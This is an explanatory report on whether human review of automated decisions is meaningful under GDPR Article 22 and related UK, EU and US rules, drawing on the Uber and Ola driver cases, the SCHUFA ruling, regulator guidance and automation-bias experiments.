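The drivers had also asked Uber how its software worked, under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court refused because it had just found that the decisions were not automated. The drivers therefore had to prove automation before they could get the information most likely to prove it. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the two organisations behind the claims, the App Drivers & Couriers Union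 (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, complained that the 2021 rulings wrongly put this burden on drivers.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. Uber's account had hardly changed. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, the company said that a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of the risk team then took the final step. Its protocols required them to examine facts beyond those the software supplied. The appeal judges wanted to know what the team, which worked in Kraków, had done about these particular drivers. Accounts of the judgment identify four things that Uber failed to show:

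- how the employees had influenced the decision about each driver, according to BDK Advokati
- that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, according to the same commentary
- what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, in a passage that TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes from the claimants' press release
- any examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and let that conversation settle whether the block became permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*

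The fourth driver lost. Uber had told him what he was accused of, whereas its messages to the other three gave no specifics. Uber also said, and he did not dispute, that it had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court found that the interview made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. All four cases had supposedly gone through the same team and protocols, so his differed in the evidence that someone had dealt with him individually.

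An interview is still fairly weak evidence of real judgment, because a reviewer can hear a driver out and then confirm whatever the software indicated. But it is stronger evidence than a protocol, which describes only what employees are supposed to do. An interview took place on a specific date between two people, either of whom could have contradicted the company's version.

The drivers' supporters have described the ruling as stronger than it was. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the court found that the human review was "nothing more than a symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, describes the finding in much the same way. In the wording given by TaxiPoint and WageIndicator, the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be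 "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's failure to prove this leaves open whether the employees in Kraków approved every alarm unread or investigated carefully and kept poor records. The team's override rate, or its results on a batch of deliberately planted errors, would have been far better evidence for either side.

Summaries of the case also conflict on more basic points. WageIndicator's entry concludes that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which was the 2021 result and contradicts the entry's own reasoning. The court issued three judgments that day, and Mike cites the one on human review as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796, but the number is probably 793. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš's Dutch case note on all three, cites 793 for the court's refusal of one driver's request, which fits the dispute over deactivations. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024)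 gives the docket number as 200.295.742/01.

### What Uber had to explain

After this finding, the Court of Appeal ordered Uber to provide the information it had withheld. Under the standard Metikoš quotes, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help cheats avoid detection. The court replied that secrecy might justify withholding some details, but not everything.

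Six months later the drivers returned to the District Court, which found on 5 October 2023 that Uber had not complied in the case of two of them. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, which accrued at €4,000 a day with no upper limit. According to ADCU, a party to the dispute, Uber had supplied only more information about its human review and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports Uber's response that "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the accounts and that a human team had reviewed the decisions.

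Uber faced a penalty of €4,000 a day at this stage, so if it had records of a careful investigation, it had good reason to produce them. It produced none, which makes the worse interpretation of the Kraków team's work more likely. This does not settle the matter, because the order concerned the software's logic, and even perfect records of the human review would not have satisfied it.

The other two judgments of April 2023 extended Article 22 to decisions other than dismissals. In 2021 the District Court had found that drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, were entitled to an explanation of only one of its systems, which fined them automatically when it classed a trip as invalid. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised such a right. The District Court held that the drivers had not shown the systems for assigning trips affected them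 significantly enough. The Court of Appeal went further and ordered explanations of how Ola used its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores", and of how Uber allocated work and set pay.

TaxiPoint quotes the court as reasoning that Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger a driver carries, so its "successive decisions" together determine what the driver earns. This makes sense because a few cents per trip add up over a year, but it also makes a human alternative harder to imagine. A person can reconsider a dismissal in an afternoon, but nobody can review every fare offer while the passenger waits. A human could at most examine the pattern of fares over a month or change the rule behind it, and explaining that rule may help drivers more than reviewing any single fare.

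### The 2026 fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. The only larger fine under the GDPR is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring data to the United States.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers, complained to the French authority, CNIL. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists what the Dutch authority counted as automated decisions: temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so it did not have to assess the quality of any human review.

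CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivations for fraud. The Court of Appeal ruled on deactivations of that kind in 2023, and Uber says it has always used human reviewers for them. The fine concerns an earlier point in the process, when the software has cut off a driver and no human has yet looked at the case, so it adds nothing to what is known about the Kraków team.

Uber said it would appeal. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company objects that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

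The second objection directly contradicts the authority's finding, and Uber's own position is not entirely clear. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivated accounts permanently by machine alone, which suggests that it once did. Reuters also gives the period as 2018 to 2022, while DutchNews gives it as 2020 to 2022. An appeal court may well have to determine whether permanent deactivations were fully automated from Uber's internal logs, which would be better evidence than either side's statements.

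The figure of 126 underestimates the problem because it covers only deactivations for low ratings in a single year. It leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud.

Uber's description of the suspensions as "usually" brief does not show how quickly it resolved them. A suspension from Friday evening to Monday morning is brief, but it costs a driver a weekend's fares. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that drivers had lost all income "from one moment to the next". Judging between her description and Uber's would require the median length of a suspension, the length of the slowest tenth, and the share that Uber lifted after human review. If most suspensions ended with the driver reinstated, the human review worked, but only after drivers had lost income.

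### When a score is the decision

In the Uber cases, the software and the supposed reviewers belonged to the same company. Lending often involves two companies, one that calculates a credit score and another that decides on the loan. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered that arrangement in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts. Biber recounts that in 2018 a person with a negative score asked the company how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The applicant complained to the data protection authority without success, and in 2021 the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered credit scores.

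There was a reasonable argument that Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, because SCHUFA only supplies a score and a bank employee decides what to do with it. In 2021, Gellert and colleagues still thought that Article 22 arguably did not apply if a bank employee refused a loan on an AI system's recommendation.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise, as Mike explains, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision into stages and putting a person at the last stage. Article 22 would then not cover the credit bureau, because it made no decision, or the bank, because a person was involved in its decision. The applicant could not claim an explanation or a review from either.

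In its ruling, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It did not make its own inquiry into how bank employees use scores, because in this type of case it interprets the law and leaves the facts to the national court. The finding is close to an override rate and describes a pattern across many applicants. The Amsterdam judges, by contrast, had looked for evidence about individual drivers.

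*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, under the ruling, what matters is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had the formal and actual power to decide otherwise. On this reading, a bank cannot satisfy the law just by giving its loan officers authority to override the score, because it also matters how far their decisions depend on the score in practice.

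Suppose Marta's bank buys scores from a bureau, and in one year 400 applicants score below the bureau's threshold. If loan officers approve 4 of them, the score has practically determined the outcome, but if they approve 120, it plainly has not. The Court of Justice set no percentage to separate the two cases, so a bank whose officers approve 40 cannot be sure which one it falls under.

Even the figure of 4 does not prove that the officers deferred to the score, because the score may have been right. A blind double decision would help settle this. If officers who never saw the scores approved a quarter of these people, the officers who did see them must have been following the scores. No court has yet had to decide how much weight such evidence carries, but it would be close to the best evidence a lender could offer in defence of its human review.

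The ruling also affects whom Marta can ask for help. If the score is the decision, the bureau that produced it must comply with Article 22, including the safeguard of human intervention where that applies. A bureau employee could correct the seven months that the software mistook for unemployment but could not approve the loan. Marta would then have to take the corrected score back to the bank and reapply, which doubles the steps in a human route that was already slower than the automated one.

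### The explanation needed to contest a decision

Even a well-staffed review does little to help someone who does not know what to tell the reviewer. Marta does not know that the software misread her parental leave, so her first letter can only ask the bank to look again. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 on what information people in her position can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the check had produced its result.

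Mike reports that the court tied the right to information in Article 15 to the rights in Article 22(3). An explanation is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, so it has to be concise and intelligible to them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) summarises a second requirement, that the explanation be complete enough for the person to check whether the decision was accurate and to see a verifiable causal link between the method and the result. Providing a mathematical formula would meet neither requirement. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome.

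An explanation of that kind would be decisive for Marta. If the bank wrote that it had counted seven months without employment and would otherwise have approved the loan, she would know at once what was wrong and which document to send. A reviewer who has her employer's letter is also much less likely to defer to the automated decision than one who has only the file that caused the error.

A company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision just by invoking trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had rejected Uber's blanket refusal on similar grounds two years earlier. Sweden's data protection authority had gone further on one point in 2022, when it fined the payments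 company Klarna partly because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used without stating which circumstances would always lead to a refusal.

However, these rights may depend on whether the decision was solely automated, the issue on which the Uber drivers lost in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Article 15 requires an explanation only of solely automated decisions. Metikoš disagrees, noting that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Mike says the member states' courts are still divided.

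The Dutch interpretation gives companies an incentive to argue that humans took part in a decision, because a firm that persuades a court of this does not have to offer a human review or explain the software's role. The Austrian interpretation is much more useful for testing whether a human check is genuine, because a person could first obtain the explanation and then use it to judge whether the reviewer had added anything.

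### When regulators accepted human review

Courts and regulators have also found that humans took part sufficiently. Mike collects several national decisions from before SCHUFA that came out on either side:

| Decision | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2019: Svea Ekonomi, a lender | Nothing; the system excluded credit applicants on age alone | Article 22 applied |
| Spain, January 2021: Caixabank | Employees made individual credit and pricing decisions, using automated customer profiles | Article 22 did not apply |
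| Portugal, May 2021: a university's exam-monitoring software | Professors would see a fraud score and decide whether to investigate | Their final say was not enough |
| Spain, 2022: Grindr, a dating app | Employees analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts | No breach of Article 22 |

The Portuguese case looks most like an ordinary human review. A university proposed using software to monitor students through their webcams and estimate how likely each one was to be cheating. It argued that its professors would still make the final decision. But the data protection authority noted that they would have no guidance on how to interpret the scores and no criteria for departing from them, and concluded that they might routinely confirm the system's results. Since the software was only a proposal, this was a prediction about how professors would behave. It was a sensible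 prediction, and laboratory experiments can test it.

The two Spanish decisions went the other way because employees, as the regulator understood their work, exercised their own judgment. Mike doubts that the Grindr decision would be as easy today. Since SCHUFA, having a human look at the output is no longer enough, and he asks whether employees who moderate content on a very large scale have a real opportunity to disagree with the system. Knowing how many cases each employee handles per hour would do much to answer that question.

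Caixabank succeeded on Article 22, but the regulator still fined it €6 million because it had told customers too little about the profiles it built and had not obtained valid consent. A company with a genuine human review can therefore still breach other parts of the GDPR.

Mike also relays a proposal by the legal scholar Claudio Sarra about the burden of proof. A decision would count as solely automated unless the company showed that a human had intervened in that specific case in a way that would have altered the outcome. General monitoring of the system would not be enough. The company should bear the burden because only it has the records. But requiring that the intervention would have altered the outcome is too strict if taken literally. A careful reviewer who agrees with the software changes nothing, and the court accepted the fourth Uber driver's interview as human intervention even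 though he still lost his account. It would be more reasonable to require proof that the reviewer could have changed the result and had considered doing so.

Some courts have ruled against automated systems without deciding whether humans took part. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies and reported people who might be committing welfare fraud. The claimants relied partly on Article 22. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, but gave no opinion on whether the report was an automated decision. It did not have to, because the legislation already violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

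Italian judges ruled similarly in 2019, after an algorithm had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. Biber quotes the administrative court of Lazio, which relied on the Italian constitution and the right to a fair hearing in holding that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in official decisions. This requirement for human judgment is stronger than any in Article 22. But neither the Dutch nor the Italian judges examined a human reviewer at work, so their rulings offer little help in telling a real review from a nominal one.

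### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The law behind these rulings may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation that would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would state when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The permitted grounds would still be a contract, a law or explicit consent.

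The most important change is to the contract exception. At present, it applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract, which a bank that employs loan officers would struggle to show. Under the Commission's text, the bank could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The safeguards in paragraph 3 would remain, so Marta could still ask for a human after the refusal. But banks would have less reason to involve a person before the decision, so applicants would depend more on reviews they request afterwards. It would then be more important to know whether those reviews ever change anything. The proposal is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position only on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament must also agree to any change.

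### Cost, speed and outcome

Litigation is good at exposing a review that did not happen or that left no record. A judge can demand names, dates and reasons, and can draw conclusions if a company fails to produce them despite having every incentive to do so. Missing records did not hurt Uber in 2021, when the drivers did not challenge its account, but they counted against it in 2023 because the court expected it to explain its employees' part in the decision.

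The cases that reach court are a poor sample, though. The Uber drivers were supported by a union and a campaigning organisation. Someone who loses an €8,000 loan is unlikely to spend years on a lawsuit, and a company that quietly reverses its mistakes gives people no reason to sue. We therefore cannot infer how often human review is nominal from the number of cases won and lost. Uber made a similar point after the 2023 ruling, saying that the judgments concerned only a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

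A court is also a slow human alternative. Drivers who had lost their accounts by the end of 2020 waited until April 2023 for a ruling in their favour, and in October two of them were still waiting for the explanation. None of the rulings compared the time or money people spent on the human route with what they would have spent on the automated one.

Outcomes have had as little attention. The fourth driver got an interview and still lost his account. The court did not need to ask whether drivers Uber interviewed kept their accounts more often than drivers it did not interview. That comparison would show whether the interviews affected outcomes, provided that Uber did not choose whom to interview based on the strength of the evidence.

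A Dutch class action from 2026 comes closer to measuring results. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting pay and assigning trips without human involvement. The claimants commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses from data on actual trips. In its preliminary report, Oxera concludes that 48 percent of the drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7 percent and the average loss was £5,337.

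These are one side's estimates, and no court has examined them. The Dutch figure implies that about half of the drivers there did not lose, so the case will probably depend on how Oxera separated the effect of the software from changes in demand, fuel prices and the number of drivers. Even if Oxera's figures for what drivers lost under automated pay-setting are correct, they cannot show what the same drivers would have earned if a human had set their pay.

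## What regulators require of human review

Regulators describe in advance what a human review should involve, whereas a court examines a review after someone has already lost a loan or an account. Organisations can use the regulators' guidance to design and test their reviews. The Dutch data protection authority and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) have each published detailed guidance, and the ICO's interprets a British law that has diverged somewhat from its European counterpart.

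### How the UK replaced Article 22

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, an article by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, explains that these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define meaningful involvement and only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated analysis that evaluates or predicts something about a person). Article 22D lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could therefore use regulations to settle the kind of question that the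 Amsterdam judges had to answer from evidence.

Article 22B narrows the old general prohibition to decisions that use sensitive data, still with exceptions. It also bars organisations from relying on one legal ground, which covers a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes. Otherwise, an organisation with a lawful reason to use the data may let software decide, provided it offers the safeguards in Article 22C. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

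If Marta's bank were British, it would no longer have to show that automation was necessary for her loan contract. Marta would then depend more on requesting a human review, as she would under the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal. The British safeguards would protect her better than the EU's in one respect, because they apply whatever legal ground the bank relies on.

The same Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under this test, the 1,000 decisions that Anna, the hypothetical employee, confirmed without opening a file would not count as entirely automated, because she had the opportunity to reject each one.

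The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, closed its consultation on 29 May, and planned a final version for winter 2026. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's criteria therefore remain a draft, though they show how the regulator reads the law.

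### What an organisation should be able to show

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says the guidance poses practical questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The March consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has the same four parts and warns that it is not a checklist, because which questions matter depends on the context. The draft mainly concerns review before the decision.

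The ICO's list is shorter. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria for human involvement before a decision, and *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) repeats them almost word for word for review on request. Neither regulator sets a numerical pass mark for any of its criteria, but an organisation can measure most of them.

A written policy or job description can prove that reviewers have formal authority to change the result, but not that they feel free to use it. The Dutch draft describes Polish job centres where employees read in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. The employees feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm. To measure authority in practice, a bank could calculate each reviewer's override rate and count the steps needed to approve a result and to reverse one. If agreeing with the software takes one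 click and disagreeing takes a form and a manager's signature, the process discourages disagreement. The bank could also use an anonymous survey to ask reviewers what happened the last time they overruled the software.

Both regulators recommend looking at how often reviewers change decisions. The Dutch draft treats this rate as a starting point for further investigation. The ICO tells organisations that if reviewers often reverse decisions when people ask for a review, the automated system may have a problem. It gives no similar warning about a rate near zero, such as Anna's.

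On competence, the Dutch authority expects reviewers to be able to make the decision themselves and to understand broadly how the algorithm reaches its results. Records of who attended a training course say little about either. The draft's suggested training questions would make a better test, because a reviewer can get them wrong:

- Which inputs affect the result most?
- How does the result change if one of them changes?
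- How often does the algorithm make mistakes?

Marta's bank could ask its loan officers how the software treats seven months of parental leave. An officer who doesn't know is unlikely to notice the error in Marta's file. The draft also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, a small version of the blind double decision.

Reviewers also need the relevant information. For review on request, the ICO wants them to have the data and original facts that the system used, and to consider whatever the person sends in. Under the Dutch draft, they also need facts that the algorithm could not have known. In one example, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human assessor sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment. An auditor can sample files, list the facts that mattered in each, and check how many the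 reviewer could see. System logs will often show which documents the reviewer opened.

The Dutch authority warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, and that a red risk score or the label "potential fraudster" can influence how the reviewer interprets everything they read afterwards. A bank could test the effect of the score by showing some officers the file first and others the score first, then comparing their decisions on the same cases.

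Time and caseload are probably the easiest to measure, because case-management systems usually record when someone opens and closes a file. The Dutch draft includes questions about how long reviewers have, how many cases they assess each day and whether they must meet a quota. It does not give an ideal time because that depends on the decision. The ICO's five criteria do not mention time.

Comparing the number of cases with the staff time available can sometimes rule out a real review. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take one person about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks of 37.5 hours. Two recruiters working full time for two weeks would have 54 seconds per application. A longer average time per application is less conclusive, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

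Human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision, while a person can still change it. An organisation can check this by comparing when each review happened with when the decision took effect. Deciding what counts as an effect is harder, since even a temporary measure can leave someone without work, as with the driver suspensions behind Uber's 2026 fine. In a letter to the Dutch tax office about its selection software, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan under which being selected as a risk has significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention.

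Review on request comes later. British organisations must act on a request within a month, but can extend this by two months if the request is complex. This is one of the few time limits in either regulator's text, and under it Marta's bank could take three months over a complex request.

Finally, the ICO says organisations should keep a record of how a human took part. A useful record is one the reviewer writes at the time, listing the evidence they considered and the reasons for the result. An auditor can test the records by giving a sample to someone outside the team and asking them to reconstruct the reasoning. Identical wording in hundreds of files would be a bad sign. If Uber had kept such records about its Kraków team, it could have answered most of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's questions.

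The ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement, because people whose files nobody checks still get a solely automated decision. An auditor can still judge a team's reviews from a random sample, but the team must have reviewed every file.

### What the ICO found among employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, which it reports in *Recruitment rewired*. Most employers said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates for the next stage. The evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

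In one case study from the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. But the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated.

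Two people who apply for the same job on the same day can therefore go through different processes. The manager considers the successful candidate's application but rejects the other with a click, even though the rejected candidate has more reason to want human judgment. An employer that measured its review by average time per candidate could miss this. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 100 green candidates and five seconds on each of 300 red ones, the average is about two and a half minutes. Separate averages for each colour would reveal the problem.

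These employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they did not think they were making automated decisions. But many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO regards as a good starting point.

The ICO based its findings on voluntary conversations, which it distinguishes from an audit or investigation. It says "most", "many" and "frequently" without giving counts, and names no employers or tools. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than others, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere, but nobody can tell from these data. The ICO also notes in *Key findings* that its work did not cover outcomes, so it can report that managers barely looked at candidates rated red, but not how many of them would have progressed after a proper reading.

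The regulator's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), claims more broadly that oversight varies widely among organisations. It cites a government survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84 percent said they checked automated outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and 2 percent reported no oversight. The survey is weak evidence about human review of decisions because the businesses described their own practice and much of their AI makes no decisions about people. The manager in the case study could also have truthfully said that someone checked the output.

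The assessment also reports that 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10 percent of the large ones. It suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Another possible explanation, based on the recruitment findings, is that businesses call a system "decision support" when no person is really deciding. If that mistake is common outside recruitment, the 1 percent figure is too low.

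### Opt-outs in California and New York City

The British rules let an organisation choose between involving a human before the decision and offering one afterwards. Neither option gives people a separate human route from the start. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, approved in September 2025, come closer to providing one.

California's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law that use software to make significant decisions without human involvement, in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using software this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people in advance about the technology, let them opt out and explain how they will make decisions about anyone who does. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has 15 business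 days to stop.

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides a *human appeal*. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, know how to interpret the software's output, and consider other relevant information, including what the person submits. The business must explain how to appeal and keep the method easy to use. Many businesses will probably prefer this exception, since it requires human review only on request and people who got what they wanted have no reason to appeal.

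A business need not offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal when it uses software to assess how well they would perform in the job, if that is the software's only use in the hiring decision, the software works for that purpose, and it does not unlawfully discriminate. If Marta lived in California, she would probably have no right under these regulations either, because the state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a borrower gives a bank.

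Where the opt-out does apply, the business may not retaliate against people who use it. But the regulations don't limit how much slower or stricter the alternative process may be, so a business could comply fully and still fail every test of equivalence.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is weaker than its wording suggests. The city has enforced it since July 2023 against employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or employees for promotion. The law covers a tool only if the tool's score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way, including by a human. This test is based on the weight given to the score, much like the Court of Justice's reasoning in SCHUFA, and has little to do with the reviewer's qualifications.

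New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated employment decision tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation. However, under the city's implementing rules, the employer does not have to provide an alternative process and may refuse a request unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles the candidate to an accommodation. The law also requires a yearly bias audit of the tool, but not of the alternative.

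### When a review meets every criterion

The ICO's hiring manager had authority to advance a red candidate, training in the right procedure, access to the candidate's answers, and a chance to act before the rejection went out, so the review met nearly every criterion on paper. It failed because the manager did not consider the red candidates' answers, which the ICO could establish only because it had evidence of how managers worked.

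A reviewer can have the authority, competence, information and time to make a real judgment and still defer to the software. A manager who spent five minutes on every candidate rated red might read each answer in light of the score and find reasons to agree with it. Laboratory experiments have found such deference even among well-qualified reviewers. Adequate review times and good records do not rule it out, since a reviewer can write a fluent justification for a conclusion that came from the software.

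The Dutch draft suggests that organisations carry out "mystery shopping", deliberately introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. An employer could attach red scores to the answers of 60 plainly strong candidates, mix them with the real files, and count how many of those scores the manager overrules. A reviewer who misses one such error in 20 has only about a 5 percent chance of catching all 60, so a perfect result would be fairly convincing evidence that the manager misses fewer than that. The employer would have to use invented candidates or correct the scores before sending any rejections.

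This kind of testing has drawbacks. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly, and a test that uses obvious errors may show only that reviewers catch obvious ones. The test is also optional. In the British draft, the ICO's chapters on human involvement and safeguards do not mention it, so a company can follow the draft without learning how often its reviewers miss mistakes.

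There is still a good case for regulating the process, because the law protects individuals, and excellent average results do not help an applicant whose file nobody read. A regulator can also check access, authority and timing before anyone suffers harm. According to the ICO's impact assessment, when an automated decision goes wrong, the person affected often bears the consequences instead of the organisation. That is a reason to require human review before the decision takes effect, rather than wait for errors to show up in the statistics.

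Rules about results could also be easy to game. If a regulator required reviewers to change at least 5 percent of decisions, a team could comply by reversing cases at random, as the hypothetical Carla did. A fixed minimum review time would suit neither mortgage decisions nor parking permit decisions. Detailed standards also take more work to write and follow. The ICO considered specifying which stages of automation meaningfully involve a human and commissioning a review of technical measures. It rejected that option partly because the work would take longer and could overburden small organisations.

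These arguments are strong against a universal quota but much weaker against requiring a large organisation to test its own reviewers and publish the results. A bank that already logs every file could plant a few dozen errors a year at modest cost and report how many its reviewers caught, without having to meet a target. A regulator could then look more closely at the banks whose reviewers caught very few.

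## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

Suppose an employer attaches 60 wrong red scores to strong candidates, and the hiring manager accepts 24 of them. This test does not show how many of the 24 mistakes the score caused, because people also misjudge applications without software, and the manager might have rejected some of those candidates anyway. To find out, the employer needs other managers to judge the same candidates without the score. Laboratory experiments on automation bias include this comparison.

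### Separating deference from justified agreement

In a typical experiment, researchers choose cases with known answers and randomly divide the participants into two groups. One group sees only the cases, and the other also sees a machine's advice, some of which is wrong. Suppose Marta's bank did this with 100 old loan files for which it knows the right decision, and the software is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

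| Correct decisions by | Software right (80 files) | Software wrong (20 files) | All 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without advice | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Officers with advice | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Software alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Officers with advice repeat 12 of the software's 20 mistakes. But officers without advice make 6 of those mistakes too, so the advice accounts for only the other 6. The advice also prevents 10 mistakes on the remaining files, which makes the officers slightly more accurate overall.

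That does not help Marta, whose file is among the 20. An officer who has not seen the refusal has a 70 percent chance of getting her file right, and one who has seen it has a 40 percent chance. This difference is the main argument for an opt-out over review on request. The bank could reply that the software alone gets 80 files right, so its officers make decisions worse on average. Both arguments are correct, and people who disagree about human oversight often draw different comparisons from the same kind of table.

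*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) used a more detailed version of this design with 528 people who screened résumés. It compared their choices when they received no recommendations, neutral recommendations, or recommendations biased in one direction or another. The neutral recommendations help separate the effect of receiving any advice from the effect of its bias.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A *commission error* means following a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer confirms Marta's refusal with her payslips in the file. An *omission error* means failing to act because no alert appeared, as when an officer never looks at Marta's work history because the bank's software failed to flag an unusual employment gap. Planting wrong red scores tests only for commission errors. To test for omission errors, the employer would have to plant problems that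 the software doesn't flag.

### From flight simulators to mammograms

The early experiments came from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) counted the mistakes people made flying a simulator, some with a computer aid that monitored the systems and suggested what to do, and some without. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

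A related report, *Automation*, compares performance on the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the omission errors to the aid and rules out a general tendency towards complacency. The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

Whether advice helps overall therefore depends partly on how often the researchers make it fail. In the loan example, the software is wrong on about 20 files in 100. If it were wrong on 50, and the officers' success rates on each kind of file stayed the same, they would get about 64 files right with the advice and more than 72 without it. The experiment would then find that the advice lowers accuracy, even though the officers' tendency to defer had not changed. The share of wrong advice that people follow is a more useful result than their overall accuracy.

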